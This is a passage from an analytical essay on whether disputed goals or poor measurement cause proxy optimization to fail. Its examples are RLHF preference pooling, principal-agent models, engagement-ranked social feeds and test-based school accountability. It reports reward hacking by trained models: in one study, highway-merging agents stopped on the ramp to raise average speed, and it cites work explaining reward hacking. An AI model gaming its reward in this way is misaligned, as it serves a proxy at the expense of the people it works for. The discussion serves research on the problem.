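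Worst cases may also be rare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses real choices about who should get a kidney, where to send donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare, and which chatbot answers are better. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Under that assumption, pooled RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as picking a random labeler for each question and following that person's choice. In the college example, the chatbot would give the aid information 20% of the time, for an average benefit of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 1.04. That is better than the 0.8 from always giving the highest-scoring content, but only about half of the possible 2.0.

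Following random individuals can in theory waste almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find this structure in any of the four datasets, and the losses were limited. In the kidney and food data, people mostly differed in how strongly they felt, not in which option they favored. The losses were also smaller where the average majority was larger, as the hypothesis would predict, but four datasets are too few to establish a pattern. In the chatbot data, even the model with the best possible average benefit left some people worse off than random answers would have.

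### Leaving out part of the goal

Some theories of bad incentives involve no disagreement. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer (the principal) who pays a worker (the agent) to do several things. One of their examples is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which a standardized test measures, or on curiosity and creative thinking, which it doesn't. A bonus for test scores gets the teacher to work harder on basic skills and spend less time on everything else.

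In a simple version of the model, luck plays no part in the scores and the teacher would put some effort into both activities without a bonus. The best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is then

bonus = B₁ − B₂ · k,

where B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills, and k is the effort on thinking skills that the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and k is 0.4, the best bonus is 0.6. If every hour on basic skills comes straight out of the time for thinking skills, k is 1 and the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

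This model has only one employer, and the trouble comes from poor measurement. But the formula also shows how poor measurement can make a dispute worse. Suppose one parent thinks B₂ is 1 and another thinks it is 3. With k at 0.4, the first parent should want a bonus of 0.6, and the second should want no bonus, since 1 − 3 × 0.4 is less than zero. They agree about the value of basic skills and about how teachers behave, but disagree about whether to reward basic skills. If a test could also measure thinking skills perfectly, the right bonus for basic skills would be B₁ whatever B₂ was, and the parents would disagree only about the bonus for thinking skills.

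Holmstrom and Milgrom also described jobs where the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. A homeowner could easily pay a builder extra for finishing on time. But if the job is worthless without careful work, and nobody can measure care, the bonus would do more harm than good. The argument assumes that builders will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns nothing if everything gets the same reward, so a developer can't copy this solution directly. The nearest equivalent may be to train a language model only lightly, so that it keeps most of the behavior it learned from human writing.

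The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite is also about measurement. Electronics companies tend to employ their own sales staff in some districts and in others use independent agents, who usually work under stronger incentives. The best predictor of which arrangement a company used was how hard its managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. Most of the other factors that economists had proposed had little effect. Everyone in these companies presumably wanted more sales, so the pattern supports the rival explanation that difficulty of measurement matters rather than disagreement about the goal.

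Several writers have applied these ideas to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared reward functions to contracts between people, which nearly always fail to cover some situations. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses the multitask model to explain reward hacking.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed what happens when a reward omits something completely. In their example, the designer of a content feed cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overall benefit is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because attention and screen space are limited. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designer builds a reward from revenue and engagement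 quality alone.

Say that the feed starts with revenue at 1, engagement and diversity at 5 each, and well-being at 7, for a total benefit of 18. Optimization first shifts resources from well-being to revenue until all four stand at 5, which brings the total to 20, the highest it can be. But the reward counts only revenue and engagement, which now add up to 10, so optimization continues until diversity and well-being fall to zero and the other two add up to about 14.1. That is then the total benefit as well, well below the initial 18. Someone who checked the feed early on, while the total was still rising, would have concluded that the reward was working.

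Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the damage can be much greater than this. If a fixed reward omits any part of the goal, enough optimization will push the overall benefit below any given level, whatever algorithm does the optimizing. The result needs two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or harmful. This tends to be true when each extra unit of a good thing brings less benefit or uses up more resources than the last.
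- At least one of the omitted things can get bad enough to outweigh the gains. In the example above, diversity and well-being stop at zero, which limits the harm.

They also found two remedies. One is to have the system hold the omitted things constant, so that every gain in the reward is a real gain. This is hard because the list of those things is long and partly unknown. The other is to keep changing the reward so that it always covers whatever matters most at the time, which works if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react.

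Like the multitask model, this one has a single person with a fixed goal, so it can't show that contested goals do worse. But disagreement about the goal could make the second remedy harder to use, because someone has to decide what matters most right now, and people with different values will give different answers. A group that benefits from the current reward may also resist changing it. The reward would then stay the same for longer, and the theorem predicts the greatest harm when the reward doesn't change.

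### Wrong weights and wrong variables

Sorting misspecifications by type roughly separates the effects of disagreement from those of poor measurement. A dispute over values tends to produce a reward that one side considers misweighted. If a city's residents disagree about how many minutes of driving a given cut in emissions is worth, better data won't settle the argument, just as it can't make a court tool satisfy incompatible definitions of fairness.

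Poor measurement is more likely to produce a reward with the wrong variables. A city that can't record how long each journey takes might use average traffic speed instead. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested this in a simulation where a system controlled some of the cars joining a highway. Small models merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger models stopped on the ramp and never merged, so the cars already on the highway could keep moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because some people never reached their destinations. Residents who disagreed about emissions could still agree that this was a failure.

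The researchers tested nine misspecified rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and diabetes treatment. They trained models of different sizes on each reward and compared the results with what they had defined as the true reward.

| What was wrong with the reward | Rewards tested | Cases where the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong variables | 4 | 3 |
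| Too small an area measured | 1 | 1 |

At first sight, these results suggest that disputes over values lead to milder failures than poor measurement does. A reward with somewhat wrong weights still gives the system some incentive to pursue every part of the goal, but a reward that omits a variable gives it no incentive to protect that variable.

But two of the three harmful cases with wrong variables were about values. In the COVID simulation, the reward counted public health and the economy but ignored political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions early, before obvious signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the researchers considered it politically damaging. In the diabetes simulation, the reward counted only the patient's health risk, while the researchers judged the outcome as a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment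 would. Larger models reduced the risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Someone who thinks health should come first could call that a success.

Leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so an extreme dispute over weights can look like a missing variable. If the COVID and diabetes cases are counted as wrong weights, three of the six rewards with wrong weights did harm, compared with two of the other three. Nine rewards are far too few to show which type is worse. The count also depends on how much the researchers optimized each reward. One of the Atari rewards with wrong weights counted as harmless when they varied the size of the model, but when they trained a model on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

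### Retreating to numbers

Disagreement might also affect which measure people choose. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials often adopt strict numerical rules because they are weak, not because the numbers are especially accurate. Experts whom the public trusts can appeal to their own judgment, but officials who face suspicious outsiders need a defense against the charge of bias, and a fixed formula provides one. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed detailed rules for weighing the costs and benefits of its dams and waterways while railroads, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. French state engineers, whose elite position was more secure, could use calculations more flexibly.

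If Porter is right, a contested goal may get a worse measure than necessary. A school board could send experienced teachers to watch lessons, but any parent who disliked the result could accuse the observers of bias. A test score is easier to defend, even if it captures less of what the parents want.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes how one company made this kind of choice, based on six months of fieldwork with its data science team. One project aimed to find better "leads," people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and whose details the company sold to dealers. "Better" could have meant several things, and the team settled on credit scores as the mark of a good lead, partly because of the data available. Passi and Barocas concluded that people negotiate the definition of such a problem as they work, and rarely think explicitly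 about values.

The car project is better evidence for convenience than for Porter's mechanism, because the team doesn't seem to have chosen credit scores to protect itself from critics. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* similarly explains the use of clicks and watch time in recommender systems by the difficulty of measuring users' well-being. Porter's own cases are about distrust, which is different from disagreement about the goal. Everyone agrees that bridges shouldn't fall down, but people who suspect the inspectors of taking bribes may still insist on a numerical test. To show that disagreement about the goal itself leads to worse measures, researchers would need cases where designers rejected a better available measure because it was harder to defend.

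If such cases are common, they make it harder to compare contestedness with difficulty of measurement. Suppose a dispute leads a school board to choose a crude test, and the crude test then causes the failure. A researcher who compared only schools with equally crude tests would find that contestedness made no difference, even though the dispute had led to the failure. The fairer comparison is between goals that people could have measured equally well, whatever measures they chose.

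### When disagreement weakens incentives

Disagreement could also make outcome-based systems safer. The economist Avinash Dixit studied common agency, in which one agent answers to several principals who want different things. In *Power of Incentives in Private versus Public Organizations* (1997), he used it to explain why public bodies tend to have weaker incentives than private companies. A public school, for instance, answers to parents, taxpayers, employers and several levels of government.

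Suppose one group pays a school 5 for each hour of exam preparation and deducts 3 for each hour of art, because art takes time away from exam preparation. Another group does the reverse. The school then gains only 5 − 3 = 2 for an hour of either, so it has little incentive to push hard on either group's measure. Since the gap between a proxy and its goal usually widens as the proxy is optimized harder, this school should produce less reward hacking than one that answers to a single demanding group. It may also make less progress toward either group's goal.

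Disagreement may not be the only cause of weak incentives. Several principals can lose control of an agent even when they all want the same thing, because each leaves the expensive work of monitoring to the others. One possible remedy is the monitoring scheme proposed in *Incentives in Common Agency*, which would lead principals with different aims to coordinate and so restore strong incentives, provided that agents' risk aversion falls quickly enough as they get richer.

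The protection also depends on each side controlling some of the incentives. A company that trains a feed usually sets the reward alone. People who dislike the reward can complain, leave or lobby for a new law, but they can't add a term to it, so their disagreement doesn't weaken the optimization. Common agency therefore suggests that a contested goal is more dangerous when one party controls the reward than when the opposing sides share control.

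RLHF falls somewhere in between, because every labeler contributes to the reward. In the simplest case, with two answers, the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes. A 99 to 1 split gives a gap of about 4.6, an 80 to 20 split about 1.4, and an even split zero. Training therefore pushes the model hardest toward one answer when labelers agree, and hardly at all when they are evenly divided. In an even split, a small difference in something else that labelers like, such as a confident tone, may decide which answer the model learns to give.

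## What happened when social media feeds were trained on engagement?

The company running a feed treats each click, reply and minute of watching as a sign of what the user wants, even though someone scrolling usually isn't trying to judge anything. People who compare answers for a reward model at least know they are making a judgment.

### How a feed scores a post

As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes, a platform removes illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user, ranks them and places advertisements among them. To rank the candidates, the company's software predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, reposting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025)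 in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The software learns to make these predictions from logs of past behavior. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, and wₖ is the weight that the company gives to that reaction.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's vacation photo and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For a post insulting a senator, the chances are 4% and 1%. If likes and replies each have a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.002 = 0.102 and the insult scores 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the photo comes first. But Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that X has given predicted replies up to 27 times the weight of predicted likes.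 Changing only the reply weight to 27 gives the photo a score of 0.154 and the insult 0.31, so the insult comes first. The order reverses once a reply counts for more than 7.5 likes.

People want different things from this ranking. Most users want to enjoy themselves and keep up with people they know. The company wants advertising revenue, which depends on holding users' attention. Journalists want the public to be well informed, and many researchers and lawmakers care about civic health, which might mean less hatred between parties or fewer false rumors. Engagement measures how well the company holds users' attention quite directly, and measures their enjoyment less directly. It wasn't designed to measure civic health or how well informed the public is.

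### Did Twitter users want the posts it chose?

Users know best what they want to see, so Milli and colleagues asked them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, then showed them both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, participants said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see others like it. They also said whether it was political and, if so, whether it expressed hostility toward the author's political opponents.

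Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any order, and the chronological feed already reflects that choice.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
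| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of chronological tweets varied. If those ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Rating the tweets' content with the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar results, so the readers' biases probably don't explain the pattern.

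Overall, the ranking did slightly better than the chronological feed at choosing tweets that people wanted, but it did worse on political tweets. This is some of the most useful evidence for the hypothesis, because it compares more and less contested material under a single reward. But political tweets also differ from other tweets in ways besides how contested they are. They may provoke more replies from people who dislike them, which would make engagement a worse measure of enjoyment even if everyone agreed that enjoyment was the goal.

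The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only two weeks. It also can't show how the ranking had already changed the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts they found through the ranking, and authors learn to write what it promotes.

### Users against their own clicks

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* how engagement can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness. They compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips may love chips, or may wish someone would take the bowl away. If the host keeps refilling the bowl, the second guest is worse off.

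In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and the thoughtful side's preferences are the ones that count. After each item, there is a probability q that the thoughtful side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to impulse, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding anything. The user leaves only when the thoughtful side has had enough and the last item had no impulsive appeal. The average number of items in a visit is then

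1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where the first part is the worthwhile items and the second is the ones the user would rather have skipped.

Suppose that a worthwhile item gives a benefit of 2, an unwanted one gives nothing, and every item costs 1 because the user could be doing something else. If q is 0.9, a visit has ten worthwhile items on average. Making the content more compulsive, by raising p, has these effects:

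| p | Average items per visit | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

Engagement rises with each step while the benefit falls. At the last step, a user who can foresee the result stops visiting, so the company sees steady growth and then a sudden loss. But longer visits can also be a good sign. If p stays at 0.5 and better content raises the number of worthwhile items from 10 to 18, the average visit has 19 items, as in the third row of the table, and the net benefit is 17. A platform that measured only visit length couldn't distinguish these two cases.

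This model has only one user, and nobody disputes the goal. The platform fails because it measures the wrong thing, and it could do better by asking people what they value. The unwanted political tweets in the Twitter audit fit this explanation well.

Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024, used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others, and compared these with each user's own values. On their scale, 1 means the same order of importance and −1 means the reverse. Posts from accounts that people followed scored 0.30 on average, but the values that X's ranking promoted scored −0.15. Replies may partly explain this difference. Likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values, whereas replies were close to neutral for Republicans (0.06) and slightly negative for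 Democrats (−0.07). Someone who replies to a post to attack it may therefore be training the ranking to show them more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues didn't test this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual reactions come from only 149 people.

### Did ranking change political attitudes?

Critics of engagement ranking often say it makes people hate their political opponents. Political scientists measure this as affective polarization, often by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and comparing the two ratings.

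During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on both sites, but after three months their affective polarization and political knowledge did not differ significantly from those of users who kept the ranked feed. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes two related experiments. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds and the other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and neither had a measurable effect on polarization.

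There are several possible reasons for these null results:

- A chronological feed isn't simply a less divisive feed. On Facebook it cut uncivil content by almost half, but raised content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, and the two changes might have offset each other.
- The participants' friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what they posted and shared.
- Meta, which owns both sites, made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking during the study. The ordinary feed may therefore have been calmer than usual.
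- The studies could have missed a small effect, since their margin of error was about 0.03 standard deviations in either direction.

An experiment on X suggests another reason. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from ranked to chronological had no such effect.

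Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the ranking leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they turn it off. If so, an experiment that turns off the ranking for people who have used it for years will underestimate its influence. But the two groups differ in other ways. Only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and since it wasn't the default, most of them had probably chosen it.

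Turning the ranking on or off had no significant effect on affective polarization or on which party people supported. The University of St. Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which might take much longer than a few weeks to change.

Reducing hostile posts directly had a clearer effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. These made up about 11% of what their 1,256 participants saw. For a week, a browser extension moved such posts down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward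 the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Seeing fewer also made people less angry and sad while they scrolled, though this didn't show up in a survey after the experiment. Most participants hadn't noticed the change.

This shows that a feed's content can affect hostility, but not that engagement ranking has raised it. Piccardi and colleagues changed the number of hostile posts, whereas Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues compared the platforms' real rankings with chronological feeds. So the case that engagement ranking serves users' own preferences badly when it ranks political content is stronger than the case that it has made users more polarized.

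### People against one another

If a company ranked posts by what users say they want to see instead of what they click on, its feed could still conflict with other people's interests. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by taking the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated and keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter chose. But almost all the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

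A feed like this would suit someone who wants a pleasant evening, but not someone who wants citizens to hear from their opponents. Surveying users about their tastes can't settle which goal should come first. But the simulation had few tweets to choose from, and people might have accepted polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, they got much less hostility without showing people more from their own side.

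The shift in opinion on X raises the same problem. Some people would call it a harm, while others would welcome more conservative voters or see nothing wrong with them. Epstein and colleagues also found that the ranking fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. In their main study, it was slightly at odds with Republicans' values (−0.04) and more so with Democrats' (−0.23). In a second study, it was slightly in line with Republicans' values (0.04). These results don't show that both sides would prefer the same replacement, so they don't meet the strictest test of a failed reward.

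The evidence for conflict within users is more direct than the evidence for conflict between them. The audit recorded both what Twitter chose for people and what they said they wanted, and found that the two differed for political posts. Studies of conflict between users show that different groups get different results from a feed, but not that their disagreement made the reward less accurate.

### Ranking by approval from both sides

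One response to this conflict is bridging-based ranking, which favors posts that people on both sides like. Suppose that 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans approve of one post, and 50% of each party approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval (55% against 50%). But a ranking that uses the lower of the two parties' approval rates ranks the second post higher (50% against 20%).

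*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of it alongside four other rankings. A browser extension changed the feeds of some of the study's 9,386 participants on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Its version, "Diverse Approval," replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable and engaging. Other rankings promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts, with or without demoting insults, or added news from reliable sources. The last showed posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties.

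Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it grows every two and a half years in the United States. Diverse Approval's estimated effect was also a reduction, but it wasn't statistically significant. It had only 1,433 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The combined effect of the five rankings was smaller than the 0.03 margin of error in the 2020 studies, so the two sets of results don't really contradict each other.

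With the changed rankings, people spent on average 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Promoting constructive posts while demoting insults worked better, reducing polarization by 0.042 standard deviations without significantly worsening people's experiences.

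That combination comes closest to a feed that different groups could accept, but it still depends on a choice of values. Participants felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Someone who believes the other party is dangerous might not want that, and an activist might think anger is sometimes necessary. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing a feed to change attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, and the experiment couldn't measure what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and authors adapted their posts to it.

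### Why platforms changed their targets

Facebook originally ranked content to increase clicks, likes, comments and time on the site, according to *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*. In 2018 the company changed its ranking weights to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said one reason was research suggesting that content from brands and publishers did less for users' well-being, as CJR recounts in *Journal series reveals concerns inaction at Facebook* (2021).

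Internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021) suggest that the change backfired. Facebook's researchers wrote that it was making the feed "an angrier place." Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the kind of content that now did well. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying," which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed was struggling to find readers for its articles on animals and self-care.

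Peretti wasn't a neutral witness, because his business depended on Facebook traffic. Facebook blamed partisan divisions on history, as Fox Business reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The memos are more persuasive because they came from inside the company. If they were right, the change failed to meet Facebook's stated aim of making people better off. The measurement also failed, because a comment counted as a meaningful interaction even when it was part of a fight.

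*How Facebook Fills the Feed*, summarizing reporting by The Washington Post, describes how Facebook kept adjusting the weights of emojis, videos and subjects. The Post reported that an angry-face reaction had the weight of five likes in 2017 and no weight by September 2020. In between, the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation. Facebook made the emergency changes around the 2020 election during the same period, when a failure would have been especially damaging and public.

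More recently, platforms have started asking users directly. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts with experience at seven major platforms agreed that many companies now predict how users would answer questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to return, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it. But users answer surveys far less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict, and engagement still has the most influence on what people see.

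## What happened when schools were judged by test scores?

Facebook's managers could change its ranking weights whenever they chose. American public schools got a single national target in 2002, and Congress took almost 14 years to replace it. Schools had strong reasons to hit the target during that time, and economists could study the effects of this pressure in detail because they had test records for millions of children.

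### Three aims and one target

In *Public Goods, Private Goods*, Labaree (1997) sorts American arguments about schools into three aims, each of which appeals to people in a different position. Democratic equality appeals to citizens, who depend on one another's judgment at elections and so want schools to prepare every child equally well for citizenship. Social efficiency appeals to taxpayers and employers, who depend on a productive workforce and so want schools to teach job skills. Social mobility appeals to parents and students, who want an advantage in the competition for good jobs. This third aim treats education as a private good that is worth more when other people have less of it.

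Sorting students into classes by ability shows how these aims conflict. People who care most about democratic equality have attacked it for giving some children a worse education. An employer may like it because different jobs need different training, and an ambitious parent will probably like it if their own child gets into the top class. All of them could accept the same figures on how sorting affects test scores and still disagree about sorting, so the goal of schooling is contested in the strict sense.

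Labaree thought this conflict was the main trouble with American schools. "Goal setting is a political, and not a technical, problem," he wrote, and he partly blamed the conflict for making schools incoherent and ineffective. This is close to the misspecification claim, but his argument is historical, and he doesn't test whether schools with more agreement about their aims do better.

Five years later, the No Child Left Behind Act gave every school the same official measure of success, its proficiency rate, which was the share of its students who passed state tests in reading and math. States had to test students every year from third to eighth grade and at least once in high school. Each state wrote its own tests and chose its own pass mark, so a school that failed in one state might have passed easily in another. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob,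 2010) explains that the rate had to make "adequate yearly progress," both for the whole school and for groups such as poor students, until it reached 100% in 2013–14. Schools that got federal aid for poor students and kept missing the target faced growing penalties, from having to let students transfer to losing their staff.

This target included something that two of Labaree's three camps wanted. Separate rates for each group appealed to people who wanted equality, and employers could welcome a workforce that could read and do arithmetic. But the rate didn't include civics or reward schools for getting one child ahead of another.

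### Did students learn more?

Texas had tried something similar in the 1990s. Its students had to pass a state test to graduate, and the scores affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle." *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of students nationwide. No rewards or penalties depend on NAEP, and teachers don't give it to their own classes. Students who had become better readers should have improved on both tests.

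Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the Texas state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, a national test, they rose by only 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, about as much as in the rest of the country. But in fourth-grade math, Texas students gained clearly more on NAEP than other American students did, though still much less than on the state test.

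The state test and NAEP also showed different trends in the gap between Black and white students. The gap shrank substantially on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP. So people who cared about equality had reason to distrust the state's figures, even though those figures seemed to show what they wanted.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these outside tests usually did well on the others. For example, the correlation between schools' average scores in math and in multiple-choice science was 0.78. But schools' averages on the state math test were essentially unrelated to their averages on the outside math test, with a correlation of 0.02. The schools weren't a representative sample, and the researchers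 were reluctant to draw conclusions from them. They didn't know what had caused the statewide pattern, but they considered narrow test preparation a plausible explanation. Texas published its test questions every year, and the next year's questions were similar.

Another team at RAND, the research organization where Klein worked, had recently praised Texas's NAEP scores. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the critical paper came out two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. The two findings are compatible, since Texas students could do well compared with students from similar backgrounds elsewhere even if the state test exaggerated their recent improvement.

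Chicago attached heavier consequences to its own test in 1996. Third, sixth and eighth graders had to reach a minimum score, and those who failed again after summer school usually repeated the year. In the fall of 1997, the city held back about a fifth of its third graders. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their jobs.

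In Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, the economist Brian Jacob summarized a study, published in full in 2005, that compared Chicago's test scores with their earlier trend and with scores in other Midwestern cities. By 2000, Chicago's math scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the earlier trend predicted, and its reading scores about 0.2 higher, while scores in the other cities had hardly changed. But on a state exam with much lower stakes, third and sixth graders' scores had been improving before the reform and continued to improve at about the same pace, so the reform seemed to have little or no effect on them.

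The state exam had more word problems, and students may have stopped trying on a test that no longer mattered, so Jacob didn't conclude that the gains were fake. When he looked at individual questions, he found that the share of correct answers had risen by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. Students also left fewer questions blank, but extra guessing could explain only a small part of the gains.

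Whether this counts as success depends partly on what people want from math lessons. Daniel Koretz, an expert on testing, argued that a higher score matters only if it shows greater mastery of the whole subject. Jacob replied that most people would value a child learning to add fractions, even if the child does no better on a different test. The two men could agree about all the Chicago figures and still weigh computation and problem-solving differently. But the Texas reading scores are harder to defend in this way, because there is no obvious reason to want children to read well on only one test.

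The best evidence that targets can improve learning comes from Dee and Jacob's study of the federal law. Some states already had similar systems before 2002, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob reasoned that if the law worked, scores in the other states should have risen further above their earlier trends. They compared scores on NAEP, a test that schools had little reason to coach for. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade math scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-grade math improved mainly among low-achieving students, and fourth-grade reading showed no consistent gain.

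They also checked whether families had moved between public and private schools, and whether states had excluded weak students from NAEP, but neither seemed to explain the results. So judging schools by the proficiency rate, a flawed proxy, still led to real improvement in one subject, arithmetic. People with any of Labaree's aims could see that as a gain, though a parent who cared only about relative advantage would want it mainly for their own child.

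### Cheating

Some teachers changed their students' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for Chicago classrooms where scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where students' answers had suspicious patterns, such as identical blocks. Either sign can occur by chance, but the two rarely occur together without cheating.

Suppose that 5% of honest classrooms have an unusual jump in scores, 5% have unusual answers, and the two are unrelated. Among 1,000 honest classrooms, about

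1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5

would have both by chance. If 45 classrooms actually have both, then about 42 of them probably cheated. The real calculation was more careful, because the two signs might be related even without cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimated the relationship from classrooms whose answers weren't suspicious enough to suggest cheating.

"Rotten Apples" found serious cheating in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true rate was probably higher, since the method would miss a teacher who gave students extra time or altered only a few answers. Students in the suspect classrooms lost most of their gains the next year, whereas students with equally large gains but no unusual answer patterns kept most of theirs. After the 1996 reforms, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving students, but not in the others.

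People who hold any of Labaree's three aims have reason to object to teachers changing students' answers. It doesn't make anyone a better citizen or worker, and it puts students with real scores at a disadvantage when they compete with students whose scores are false. So disagreement about aims can't be what makes cheating a failure. Teachers probably cheated because they could tamper with the measure and had a strong incentive to do it. A school system could make cheating harder by having outsiders give the tests, without first deciding what schools are for.

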